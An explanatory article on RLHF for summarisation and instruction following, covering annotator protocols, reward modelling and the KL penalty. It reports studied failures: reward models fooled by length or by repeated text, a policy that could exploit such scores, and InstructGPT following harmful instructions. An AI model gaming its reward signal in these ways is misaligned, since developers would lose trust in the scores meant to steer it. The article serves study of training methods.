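# Human feedback for training summarisation and instruction-following models: how annotators judge, how reliable they are, and which failures they find and miss

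## What does training a language model on human feedback involve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that people judge to be good. Paid workers, called annotators, read two or more outputs for the same request and choose the better one. Researchers train a second model to predict those choices, then train the language model further to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. OpenAI brought the method to language models between 2019 and 2022, first for summaries and then for instructions in general, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

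### What a pretrained model does

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model estimates how likely each possible next token is. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those estimates, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to the actual next token. All later training is called post-training.

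A pretrained model continues the text it is given. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows how two models responded to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built by post-training, stopped after giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

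The first output is a reasonable guess at what a web page might contain, which is what pretraining rewards, but a person who types a request wants something else. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe predicting the next token on a web page as a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. One of their sample requests asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career. On a web page, either five ideas or the next exercise on a worksheet might follow that sentence, and a good predictor has to allow for both.

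### Why imitation falls short

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained model to imitate demonstrations, which are answers that people have written as examples of what the model should produce. This teaches the model to answer a prompt rather than continue it as a document. But SFT keeps the objective of pretraining, which is to raise the likelihood of the exact tokens that a person wrote, and this objective is a poor proxy for quality.

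*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains why, and its data illustrate the point. The data were Reddit posts whose writers had added a short "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). A human-written summary that comes with a dataset is called a reference summary. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, which is tomorrow, with a girl he met at a festival a few days ago. They will cycle to the beach. He is nervous and excited, and he does not know what to bring or what to do there.

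Suppose a model has written "going to the" and gives "beach", the next word in the reference, a probability of 60%. The training penalty at that word depends only on the 60%. It is the same whether the other 40% is on "seaside", which would leave the summary true, or on "mountains", which would make it false. Likelihood training therefore treats an invented fact and a harmless synonym alike. An invented or unsupported statement is usually called a hallucination. OpenAI noted in its plain-language account of the 2020 study that a model trained to predict what a person would say might make up facts when it is unsure.

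The demonstrations are also uneven in quality. The young man's own summary describes a "first date after 3 years in a relationship" and calls him terrified. His post says that he had a girlfriend for three years but never went on a date, and that he is "a bit scared". SFT gives this summary the same weight as a better one. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators give summaries a Likert rating, which is a score on a fixed numerical scale, in this case from 1 to 7. The reference summaries got a perfect 7 for overall quality 23% of the time, compared with 20% for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate them and 45% for a model of the same size trained with human feedback.

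In training, the model predicts each word from text that a person wrote, but when it writes by itself, it also relies on its own earlier words. One odd phrase can then lead it into a kind of text that the demonstrations never covered.

### Why a word-overlap score does not help

If likelihood is the wrong target, one could instead train the model on an automatic score for whole summaries. The standard score was ROUGE, which counts the words or short runs of words that a summary shares with a reference summary. Several research groups used ROUGE as a reward in reinforcement learning before 2020.

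Stiennon and colleagues published two model-written summaries of the beach post. Summary A mentions a date at the beach with a girl the poster met a few days ago and asks what to bring and do. Summary B says that his first ever date is tomorrow, that they are cycling there, and that he is a bit nervous and excited, and it asks for tips. Each summary shares 11 of the reference's 21 words, so they score the same on the simplest measure, which counts single-word matches. Either summary would score higher if it repeated the reference's misleading phrase "3 years in a relationship".

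To test how much this matters in general, the team measured the agreement rate between ROUGE and annotators, the share of comparisons in which both favour the same output. Guessing would give 50%. When both summaries came from a model trained only by imitation, the rate was about 57%. When both came from the model trained on feedback, it fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Some of the fall is probably due to the pairs themselves, since annotators also agreed with each other less often on these better summaries. But their choices were still partly predictable. On the same pairs, the team's learned scorer matched annotators 62% of the time, and even simply choosing the longer summary matched them 56% of the time.

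Shuffling the sentences of a summary also leaves its ROUGE score largely unchanged. Stiennon and colleagues tried using ROUGE for best-of-N sampling, which means drawing N outputs and keeping the one with the highest score. Quality as judged by annotators peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than with a scorer trained on human choices.

### The three steps

Training on human feedback replaces the overlap score with people's judgements. In the form that Ouyang and colleagues described, it has three steps.

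The first step is supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Despite its faults, it remains useful because it gives the later steps a model that already attempts the task. For summaries, demonstrations already existed on Reddit, and Stiennon and colleagues kept 123,169 posts after filtering. No such archive existed for general instructions, so Ouyang and colleagues paid annotators to write answers and trained on about 13,000 prompts (the text a user gives the model).

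In the second step, annotators compare two or more outputs for the same input and choose the best one. An annotator reads the beach post and summaries A and B and picks one, and the record of the comparison contains only that choice. In the 2020 study, annotators judged how faithfully a summary conveyed the post to someone who could not see it. By that standard B looks better because it keeps the fact that explains his nerves, but another annotator might put more value on when he met the girl, which only A mentions.

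Researchers then use many such records to train a reward model. This is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it returns a single number for a post and a summary instead of probabilities for the next word. Training adjusts the model until summaries that annotators chose tend to score higher than those they rejected. It can then score summaries that no person has read, which is useful because reinforcement learning uses more summaries than people can readily judge. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, but the reinforcement learning that followed went through a million summaries, according to OpenAI.

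The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained is now called the policy, because it acts as a rule for producing outputs. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in the early work) changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Annotators take no part in this loop. The reward is reduced by a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the model it started from. Researchers can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and repeat the second and third steps.

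Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate one given text, word by word. Training on human feedback instead scores the whole answer and, as Lambert points out, also gives the model evidence of what to avoid. An invented fact can then lower the score far more than an unusual synonym, but only if annotators notice the invention and judge the summary worse for it.

Another, more practical argument for comparisons is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, which Lambert describes as a core intuition in his textbook's chapter on preference data. This holds well for a forty-word summary but is less obvious for an answer that would take a day to check. Stiennon and colleagues had already named such tasks as the hard case for future work.

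### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

Lambert traces the method to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games using people's choices between clips of gameplay.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. They started from the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and had annotators choose the best of four outputs. Style took few comparisons to teach. After 5,000, annotators preferred the new model's continuations of book passages to the untuned model's 86% of the time. The summarisation models, trained on 60,000 comparisons, became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. Such summaries are extractive, while an abstractive summary rewords the source. Annotators preferred the copied summaries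 to the human-written references, but the researchers suspected that this was partly because annotators took shortcuts in judging.

Stiennon and colleagues took up that problem in 2020 with larger, GPT-3-style models and much closer supervision of annotators. Annotators preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the reference summaries in 61% of comparisons, against 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the figure was about 70%, or 65% after correcting for its longer summaries. Because the comparisons took thousands of hours of annotators' time, the team could not also collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. The study therefore does not settle whether imitating better examples would have closed some of the gap.

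Ouyang and colleagues then extended this training from a single task to whatever users asked for. They hired 40 contractors and took most of their prompts from customers trying out OpenAI's models. Summarisation made up only 4.2% of these requests, while open-ended writing made up 45.6%. Annotators preferred the outputs of the smallest resulting model, InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, so the pretrained model already had part of the ability and careful prompting could bring it out. Annotators who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues described the result only as alignment to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their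 annotators and themselves. OpenAI later said that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection.

### Where human comparisons stand now

Post-training no longer relies on human comparisons alone. In the February 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or a test that a program must pass. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) credits such rewards with large gains in mathematics and coding, but finds them hard to apply to open-ended tasks with no answer to check against. Summarising and giving advice are largely tasks of this kind.

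Other language models now make many of the comparisons. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert says AI feedback has become the default, and estimates that it costs under a cent per prompt, compared with one to ten dollars or more for a human preference. He adds that the leading developers still use human preference data and guard it as a competitive advantage. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. Outsiders do not know the exact balance between human and AI judgements in the newest models. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released its full human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

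## How are annotators chosen, instructed and given examples to judge?

Most of what outsiders know about how annotators work comes from a few papers. OpenAI researchers described three successive protocols between 2019 and 2022. NVIDIA has published open datasets since 2023, along with the procedures it used to collect them.

### Choices made while the model trains

Ziegler and colleagues hired annotators through Scale AI, a company that supplies human annotation. Their software sent Scale a text with four candidate outputs, and Scale returned the number of the output an annotator had picked. Showing four candidates instead of two let annotators make more judgements each time they read a source text.

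The researchers gave Scale written instructions and about 100 comparisons that they had judged themselves. The instructions for Reddit posts were only a few lines long. They described a good summary as one that is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own, and a bad one as including information that is not in the post. For news articles, the researchers added a second fault, quotations that do not appear word for word in the article. They gave no guidance on copying, and the resulting models copied heavily.

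Scale first taught the task to a small group of trusted annotators. When several of them agreed on an answer, Scale turned the item into a benchmark question. It then mixed these questions with real ones for a wider pool of freelancers, kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability and removed those who did badly. All the benchmark questions used outputs from the original model, so they became distinguishable from the real ones as training changed the policy's writing.

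The timing of data collection caused the most trouble. Ziegler and colleagues collected much of their data online, meaning that annotators judged the current policy's outputs while it was still training. Where possible, the system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for annotators. It paused training when answers ran short and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. This kept the reward model's training data close to what the policy was currently writing, and for summaries it gave better results than judging only the original model's outputs. But Scale had to return answers quickly, so by the time it identified a poor annotator, some of that person's choices might already have been used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues often noticed a fall in quality only after a training run had ended.

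They also reported that a change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward in a run meant to make text more positive. The researchers had told annotators to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem once training had finished. They later suggested that any annotator should be able to stop a run, as a worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

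### Batches and closer supervision

As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting data in large batches and leaving the reward model unchanged between them. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach in 2020, which gave them time to check annotators' work before training on it.

They also dealt with annotators much more directly. They recruited through the freelancing website Upwork and two annotation companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and built their own website for the work. Before hiring many people, the researchers compared a large number of summaries themselves. They had a few annotators do the same, discussed the disagreements and only then drafted instructions.

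New annotators began with paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

In the main task, annotators first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they thought it meant, which Stiennon and colleagues called a "naive interpretation". For example, the young man's own summary of his beach date begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship". Anyone who has read his post knows what he meant, but someone who has not may well think that a long relationship has just ended. Writing the interpretation first let annotators record such an ambiguity before they read the post and resolved it. This suited the team's standard that a summary had to work for readers who could not see the post.

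The annotator then read the post and marked a 9-point scale, from confident that summary A was better to confident that summary B was. The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary the annotator preferred. They used the confidence ratings to find, for each annotator, the level above which they expected that person to agree with them 80% of the time. They used answers above that level to choose between reward models. They trained on the less confident answers too, because leaving them out made the reward model less accurate.

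The written instructions listed six criteria in order: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concise, style. The researchers told annotators that "we give higher weight to the dimensions at the top of the list". Accuracy therefore had less weight than clarity, even though invented facts were one of the team's main reasons for moving beyond imitation. The instructions gave no firm rules for weighing one criterion against another, and the researchers said annotators would learn this through practice and feedback. Much of the standard was in that feedback, so it is harder for another team to reproduce than if it had all been in the written instructions.

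Throughout the project, the researchers drew between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions from a shared pool so that they could compare annotators. Most of the other questions went to only one annotator. The researchers also occasionally did the task again themselves. They answered annotators' queries in a shared chat room, held office hours, sometimes discussed disagreements with an annotator by video call, and dismissed the weakest performers.

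The team also worried that annotators' standards might shift over the months, so most batches included comparisons between the reference summaries and summaries from the model trained only by imitation. A change in how often annotators preferred the reference summaries would have been a sign of such a shift, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

These measures brought annotators' judgements much closer to the researchers' than they had been in 2019. The researchers had defined a good summary by their own judgement, and they hired annotators because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. Close agreement therefore shows that the annotators had learned the researchers' standard, but it is weaker evidence of what Reddit readers would want.

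### Screening for InstructGPT

InstructGPT's annotators had to judge almost anything a customer might type, including requests on sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates with a four-part test. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several outputs by quality, and the researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The team wanted annotators from a range of backgrounds but could not legally hire by demographic group.

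The team looked for candidates with about 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and an average of 6 out of 7 for their written responses, but these were soft limits and it made the final choice subjectively. It recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale, and kept the group small so that it could stay in close contact with people who did the work full time. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. In a similar survey of 21 annotators from the 2020 summarisation work, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

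The customers' prompts came from a web page called the Playground. OpenAI repeatedly notified customers that it might train on what they typed. This source was not available at the start, because people seldom gave instructions to a model that could not follow them. Annotators therefore wrote the prompts for the first version themselves, basing some on the uses customers had described when they applied for access.

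Annotators saw customers' prompts without knowing who had written them or why. Ouyang and colleagues list invented but realistic examples, one of which is just "start with where". They asked annotators to infer what the customer wanted as best they could and to skip very unclear prompts. Annotators marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. The researchers acknowledged that annotators might misinterpret what a customer meant.

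Annotators first judged each output separately. They rated it on a Likert scale from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction or gave harmful advice. They then ranked all four to nine outputs for that prompt, and could rank similar ones equally. Ranking nine outputs could produce up to 36 pairwise comparisons from one reading of the prompt. To save money, the team had only one person judge most comparisons.

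### Which criterion comes first

Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT's annotators to consider whether an output was helpful, truthful and harmless. When producing training data, annotators had to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations, they instead had to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers described as what they really cared about.

The team said they did not use the second order from the start because a model that puts harmlessness first must sometimes refuse a request, and the right level of caution depends on the product it is part of. Such a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests. They left these decisions for later work.

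Under the evaluation instructions, "being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful" for most tasks, but annotators could favour the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the stakes were not high. Loan applications, therapy and medical or legal advice counted as high stakes. In borderline cases, annotators were to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

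The final evaluation thus judged the models by a standard that their training data only partly reflected. If a user asked for something harmful and one of two outputs provided it, the training instructions favoured that output if it was more helpful, whereas the evaluation instructions generally favoured the other. The comparison with GPT-3 remains fair in this respect, since annotators judged both models by the same rules. But the change makes some of InstructGPT's failures harder to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, and the priorities used in training rewarded that behaviour.

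The team also dropped an early label for "potentially harmful" outputs because it required annotators to speculate too much about how someone would use the text. A toxic paragraph could cause harm in a chatbot but be useful for training a toxicity filter, and the prompt seldom showed which use was intended, since customers were only trying out models in the Playground. The researchers replaced the label with narrower questions, including whether an output was inappropriate for a customer assistant, denigrated a protected class, or contained sexual or violent content. Annotators can answer most of these from the text itself, but their answers may miss harm that depends on how someone uses an otherwise ordinary text.

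Instructions can also have unintended effects. The InstructGPT researchers told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. They suspected this was partly why the model hedged so much, even when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin.

### Comparisons, ratings, edits and critiques

A comparison is quick to make and easy to turn into training data, but it doesn't show how good either summary is, and one is preferred even when both are bad. A rating does show this, and Ziegler and colleagues at first asked for ratings from 1 to 10. They found that two good annotators often used the scale differently. Scores clustered around values such as 7 and 8, so a careless annotator could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Annotators' scores also drifted as they got used to the changing policy's outputs. In tests on artificial tasks,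 comparisons were almost as useful as scores, and the team switched to them.

A rubric, a written description of what each score means, removes some of this freedom. When Stiennon and colleagues collected 7-point ratings to evaluate their models, they allowed no more than 5 for accuracy if a summary contained even a small detail that was missing from the post or contradicted it. A substantial error of this kind meant a 4. *HelpSteer* (2023), the first of NVIDIA's datasets, applied the same idea to general requests. About 200 annotators in the United States rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately, using guidelines that defined every level of every scale. Each annotation then received at least two human reviews.

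Annotators can also correct an output or describe its faults. The table gives invented answers in all four forms for the young man's summary of his beach post.

| Form | What an annotator might record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Another summary is better than his | How good either one is, and why his lost |
| Rating | Accuracy: 4 out of 7 | Which statement lowered the score |
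| Edit | "First date ever, going to the beach, a bit nervous. What to bring and do?" | Which of the changes mattered most |
| Written critique | It suggests that a long relationship has just ended, and "terrified" is too strong | How much each fault should count |

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking annotators for critiques or corrections instead of choices. This work is easier to check, because two people who disagree about which fault in a summary is the worst may still accept that the other has found a real one. *HelpSteer3* (2025) used this approach with more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 regions. One group wrote free-text feedback on two responses to the same conversation, and separate groups then edited the responses according to that feedback. Written feedback does not translate directly into a single reward. NVIDIA used it to train one model that writes feedback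 and another that revises answers.

### Effects of the interface

The design of the annotation interface may also affect annotators' choices, but papers on human feedback for summarisation hardly discuss it, as Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) pointed out in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*. Their team at Google Research worked with six trained in-house annotators who had spent six months using an interface in which they chose the best of five summaries. The new interface, designed after interviews with the annotators, was easier to read and let them click on a word to highlight it throughout the article and the summaries. They also used it to rank as many of the best summaries as they wished, rather than choosing only one. The annotators judged summaries of 500 documents with each interface, and three annotators saw each document.

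Agreement fell, although the researchers had expected it to rise. Chance-corrected agreement, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.59 with the old interface and 0.46 with the new one. It rose to 0.52 in the last 100 annotations with the new interface, so some of the fall was probably due to unfamiliarity. The harder task may also have contributed. The pilot shows that even experienced annotators can become less consistent when their interface and task change, but it cannot isolate the effect of the interface because the team changed both together.

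The new interface also recorded what annotators did before they submitted an answer. How often they changed their first choice was related to how well they agreed with each other. If larger studies confirm this, researchers could use these changes to find difficult comparisons without asking annotators to do extra work.

### Specialists and written reasons

As models took on harder requests, NVIDIA turned to annotators with specialist knowledge. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required a relevant degree for questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the relevant language for tasks not in English. The InstructGPT team had generally told annotators to skip items outside their expertise, though some used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they did not speak.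 According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were also still hiring human specialists in 2025, directly or through annotation companies.

Many of the tasks are conversations with several turns. The text before the final reply averages about 2,600 characters, and annotators compare only two versions of that reply, each from a different model. To avoid including text written by ChatGPT, the team replaced the assistant's earlier replies with ones from other models. The user's follow-up messages were written in answer to the original replies, which annotators never saw, so some of the conversations may be disjointed.

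Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each item independently. Annotators marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or marked both as invalid, but could not record a tie. They also justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. They were encouraged to check facts on the internet and were forbidden to use language models. Annotators working on code also considered whether it had enough comments and followed established style, and those working in other languages marked down responses written in the wrong language.

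The team then removed any item for which even one annotator had found neither response valid. For each remaining item, it kept the three judgements that were closest to each other, and dropped the item if those three still differed widely. This filtering partly explains the high agreement in the finished dataset, and it also left fewer contested cases. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues had found that filtering their own data generally made the reward model worse, although they mostly had only one judgement per comparison and so could not filter in the same way.

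More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions contributed to a dataset of about 40,000 items, making roughly 20 to 30 judgements each. That is too many people for researchers to hold video calls with. Scale recruited and managed most of them, and a translation company called Translated managed those working in other languages. Scale's annotators tended to call one response clearly better, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggested that the companies might train people differently, but also that the multilingual prompts might be easier and the responses closer in quality.

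Written reasons help researchers see whether annotators followed the guidelines. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons annotators gave for an earlier NVIDIA dataset. About 90% mentioned qualities close to the ones NVIDIA had asked annotators to judge, 5.9% mentioned style, and 1.4% mentioned factors linked to sycophancy, such as how well a response matched the user's views. NVIDIA took this as a sign that its guidance had led annotators to focus on substance. But people may leave out influences they have not noticed or know they should ignore, so the low figure for style does not prove that style had little effect.

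### Pay and working conditions

Annotators paid per comparison have a reason to hurry. Stiennon and colleagues instead paid by the hour, although they set a minimum speed for new recruits. Gooding and colleagues paid a daily rate, explicitly to encourage careful work.

There is little evidence about how annotators view the job. Of the 19 people who answered the InstructGPT survey, about 90% agreed that their pay was fair, all said they were glad to have done the work, and nearly a third found it repetitive. The survey was voluntary and anonymous, but fewer than half of the roughly 40 contractors replied, and the people who ran it also provided their work.

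The Google pilot is a reason to treat such answers with care. All six annotators wrote that the new highlighting tool was useful, but the interface's records showed that one had never used it, while another had highlighted 509 words. Gooding and colleagues thought that annotators might feel they had to praise the tool to keep their jobs, though some may not have got used to it yet.

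## How do annotators' choices become a training signal?

Annotators choose the better of two outputs, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each output. Researchers get these scores from a reward model, which they fit to the choices by assuming a simple statistical relation between choices and scores.

### From a choice to a loss

The relation is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats a comparison like a match between two players of unequal strength. Every output has an unseen score, its reward, and the probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

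P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 between them gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

The reward model's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. Suppose that, for the beach post from the first section, the model gives a score of 2 to summary B, which mentions that this is the young man's first ever date, and 1 to summary A. These scores mean it predicts that an annotator will choose B 73% of the time. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. With equal scores, the loss would be 0.69 either way. With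 a gap of 5, the loss would be less than 0.01 for a correct prediction and just over 5 for a wrong one, so the loss heavily penalises confident mistakes.

Training then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. Each comparison pushes on the gap with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the choice the annotator did not make. In the example, this is 0.27 if the annotator chose B and 0.73 if they chose A. Comparisons that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence therefore change it very little.

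A single choice shows which of two summaries should score higher, but not by how much. The model can still learn the size of the gap because it uses the same parameters to score every summary. If annotators choose the more specific summary in three out of four similar pairs, the average loss is lowest when that summary scores log 3, or about 1.1, higher than the other.

Adding 10 to every reward would leave the differences between rewards unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with annotators' demonstrations. Adding a different constant for each prompt would also fit the comparisons equally well, since annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. A reward of 2 for a summary of one post and 1 for a summary of another is therefore weak evidence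 that the first summary is better.

Ziegler and colleagues had annotators choose the best of four outputs. They modelled the probability of choosing an output as e raised to its reward, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four rewards. With only two outputs, this becomes the Bradley-Terry formula.

The model assumes that one scale can describe all annotators. A gap of 1 in B's favour could mean that each annotator chooses B 73% of the time, or that 73% of annotators always choose B and the rest always choose A.

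### What random errors do to the scores

Annotators sometimes click the wrong summary or misread a post. Suppose these mistakes reverse a random share ε of the labels. If annotators would otherwise choose B with probability p, B wins in the data with probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which is closer to 50% than p is. The reward model fits these labels, so it learns a smaller gap between the two summaries' scores. The table shows the gap that would minimise the loss if many annotators judged the same pair.

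| True gap | Learned gap, 10% of labels reversed | Learned gap, 25% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 2.14 | 1.08 |

With enough data, the better output still scores higher if errors are random and fewer than half the labels are wrong. This fits Stiennon and colleagues' finding that less confident labels were worth keeping.

But large gaps shrink most. With 10% of labels reversed, no learned gap can exceed log 9, or about 2.2, however bad the losing output is. If the true gap is 3 for one fault and 5 for a far worse one, the learned gaps differ by only 0.3. A reward model trained on careless labels can therefore rank outputs correctly but underestimate how bad the worst errors are.

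All this applies only to random errors. If annotators regularly prefer summaries with a particular fault, the reward model will learn to reward that fault, and more labels of the same kind will only reinforce it.

### Learning from rankings

Ouyang and colleagues split InstructGPT's rankings into pairs to use them with this loss. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the shortest rankings (K = 4) contain 6 and the longest (K = 9) contain 36. They dropped pairs that annotators had marked as tied.

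The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine outputs provide much less information than 36 separate judgements would. The eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking determine the other 28. All 36 also depend on one person's reading of one prompt, so a misreading can affect every pair.

At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each output in a ranking of nine appeared in eight pairs scattered through the dataset, so training could update the model's parameters on the same text eight separate times. The model overfitted after a single pass, learning peculiarities of the training examples that did not help it predict new choices.

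The team solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together as one element of a training batch. The model scores each of the nine outputs once, and the loss is averaged over all 36 pairs. A long ranking therefore counts no more than a short one, and the model needs far fewer evaluations than if it processed each pair separately. With 64 prompts to a batch, a single update could draw on as many as 2,304 comparisons. Predictions for new comparisons improved greatly.

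The team used one reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, including the one with 175 billion. A larger reward model might have predicted annotators' choices better, but its training was less stable and reinforcement learning with it would have required much more compute.

### What the summarisation reward model learned

Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the amount of training data raised accuracy on new comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling model size raised it by about 1.8 points.

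At that rate, three doublings, from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, raise accuracy by only a little over 3 points, and the next point would take roughly another 60,000 comparisons. A larger model needs more computing power but no more annotators. Accuracy could not approach 100%, because annotators often disagree about the same pair. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was almost as accurate as a single person.

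The team also built pairs with a known difference to test what the reward models base their scores on, which accuracy on ordinary pairs does not show. In one test they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the person who did something became the one it happened to. The two versions have nearly the same words, so a score based on shared words would be nearly the same for both. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model did so 92.9% of the time.

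In another test, annotators made small edits to improve existing summaries. Other people, who did not know which version had been edited, preferred the edited one 84.1% of the time. The larger reward model gave it the higher score 82.8% of the time and the smaller one 79.4%. One summary described its writer as pathetic for pining after "a guy". An annotator changed this to "my ex", and the reward rose by 0.69, which doubles the predicted odds that a reader would prefer the summary.

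The larger model had not trained on summaries of news articles, but it still agreed with annotators about them 66.5% of the time, almost as often as annotators agreed with each other (66.9%).

The researchers exposed a weakness by comparing a post's title, used as a summary, with the same title written twice. The larger model did worse on this test, favouring the single title only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

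Another test added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller model scored the version with the question higher about two-thirds of the time. A likely reason is that about two-thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships. Those posts are often written to ask for advice, so a summary that ended with a question was usually a good one. The larger model made this mistake about a quarter of the time. Both models also tended to score longer summaries higher.

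Reward models trained on the same data can also differ by chance. The order of the comparisons and the random starting values of the final layer both affected the results, so Stiennon and colleagues trained three to ten versions and kept the one that best predicted held-out choices.

### The objective for the policy

The policy could now train on the reward alone, but it would then have every reason to look for outputs that score well only because the reward model has never seen anything like them. The objective therefore includes the KL penalty. For a post x and a summary y, the full reward is:

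R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes summary y for post x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model does. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the policy has become four times as likely as the starting model to write a summary, the logarithm is 1.39, and with β at 0.05 the deduction is 0.07. If a summary has become less likely, the logarithm is negative, and the term slightly increases the reward.

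The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. The final 6.7-billion-parameter summariser used a β of 0.05 and ended 14 nats from its starting model, so the average deduction was 0.05 × 14 = 0.7. The penalty was a real constraint, since a reward gap of 0.7 corresponds to a 67% preference for the higher-scoring summary.

Fourteen nats means the policy typically gave its own summaries about 1.2 million times the probability that the starting model gave them. This ratio is a product over all the tokens in a summary. Spread evenly over 48 tokens, the maximum length, it makes each token only about a third more probable.

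Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. It also preserves variety, because without it the policy would do best by always writing the single highest-scoring summary for each post. In the 2019 work on style, Ziegler and colleagues made the penalty part of the task. They asked annotators to judge only whether a continuation was cheerful or descriptive, and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

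Small changes in β can have large effects. In 2020 the team trained three 1.3-billion-parameter policies against the same earlier reward model. The policy with β at 0.10 ended 3.8 nats from the start, the one at 0.07 ended 9.4 nats away, and the one at 0.05 ended 19 nats away, five times as far as the first.

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at very different distances. For some experiments, they therefore set a target distance and had the software raise or lower β by up to 2% at each update.

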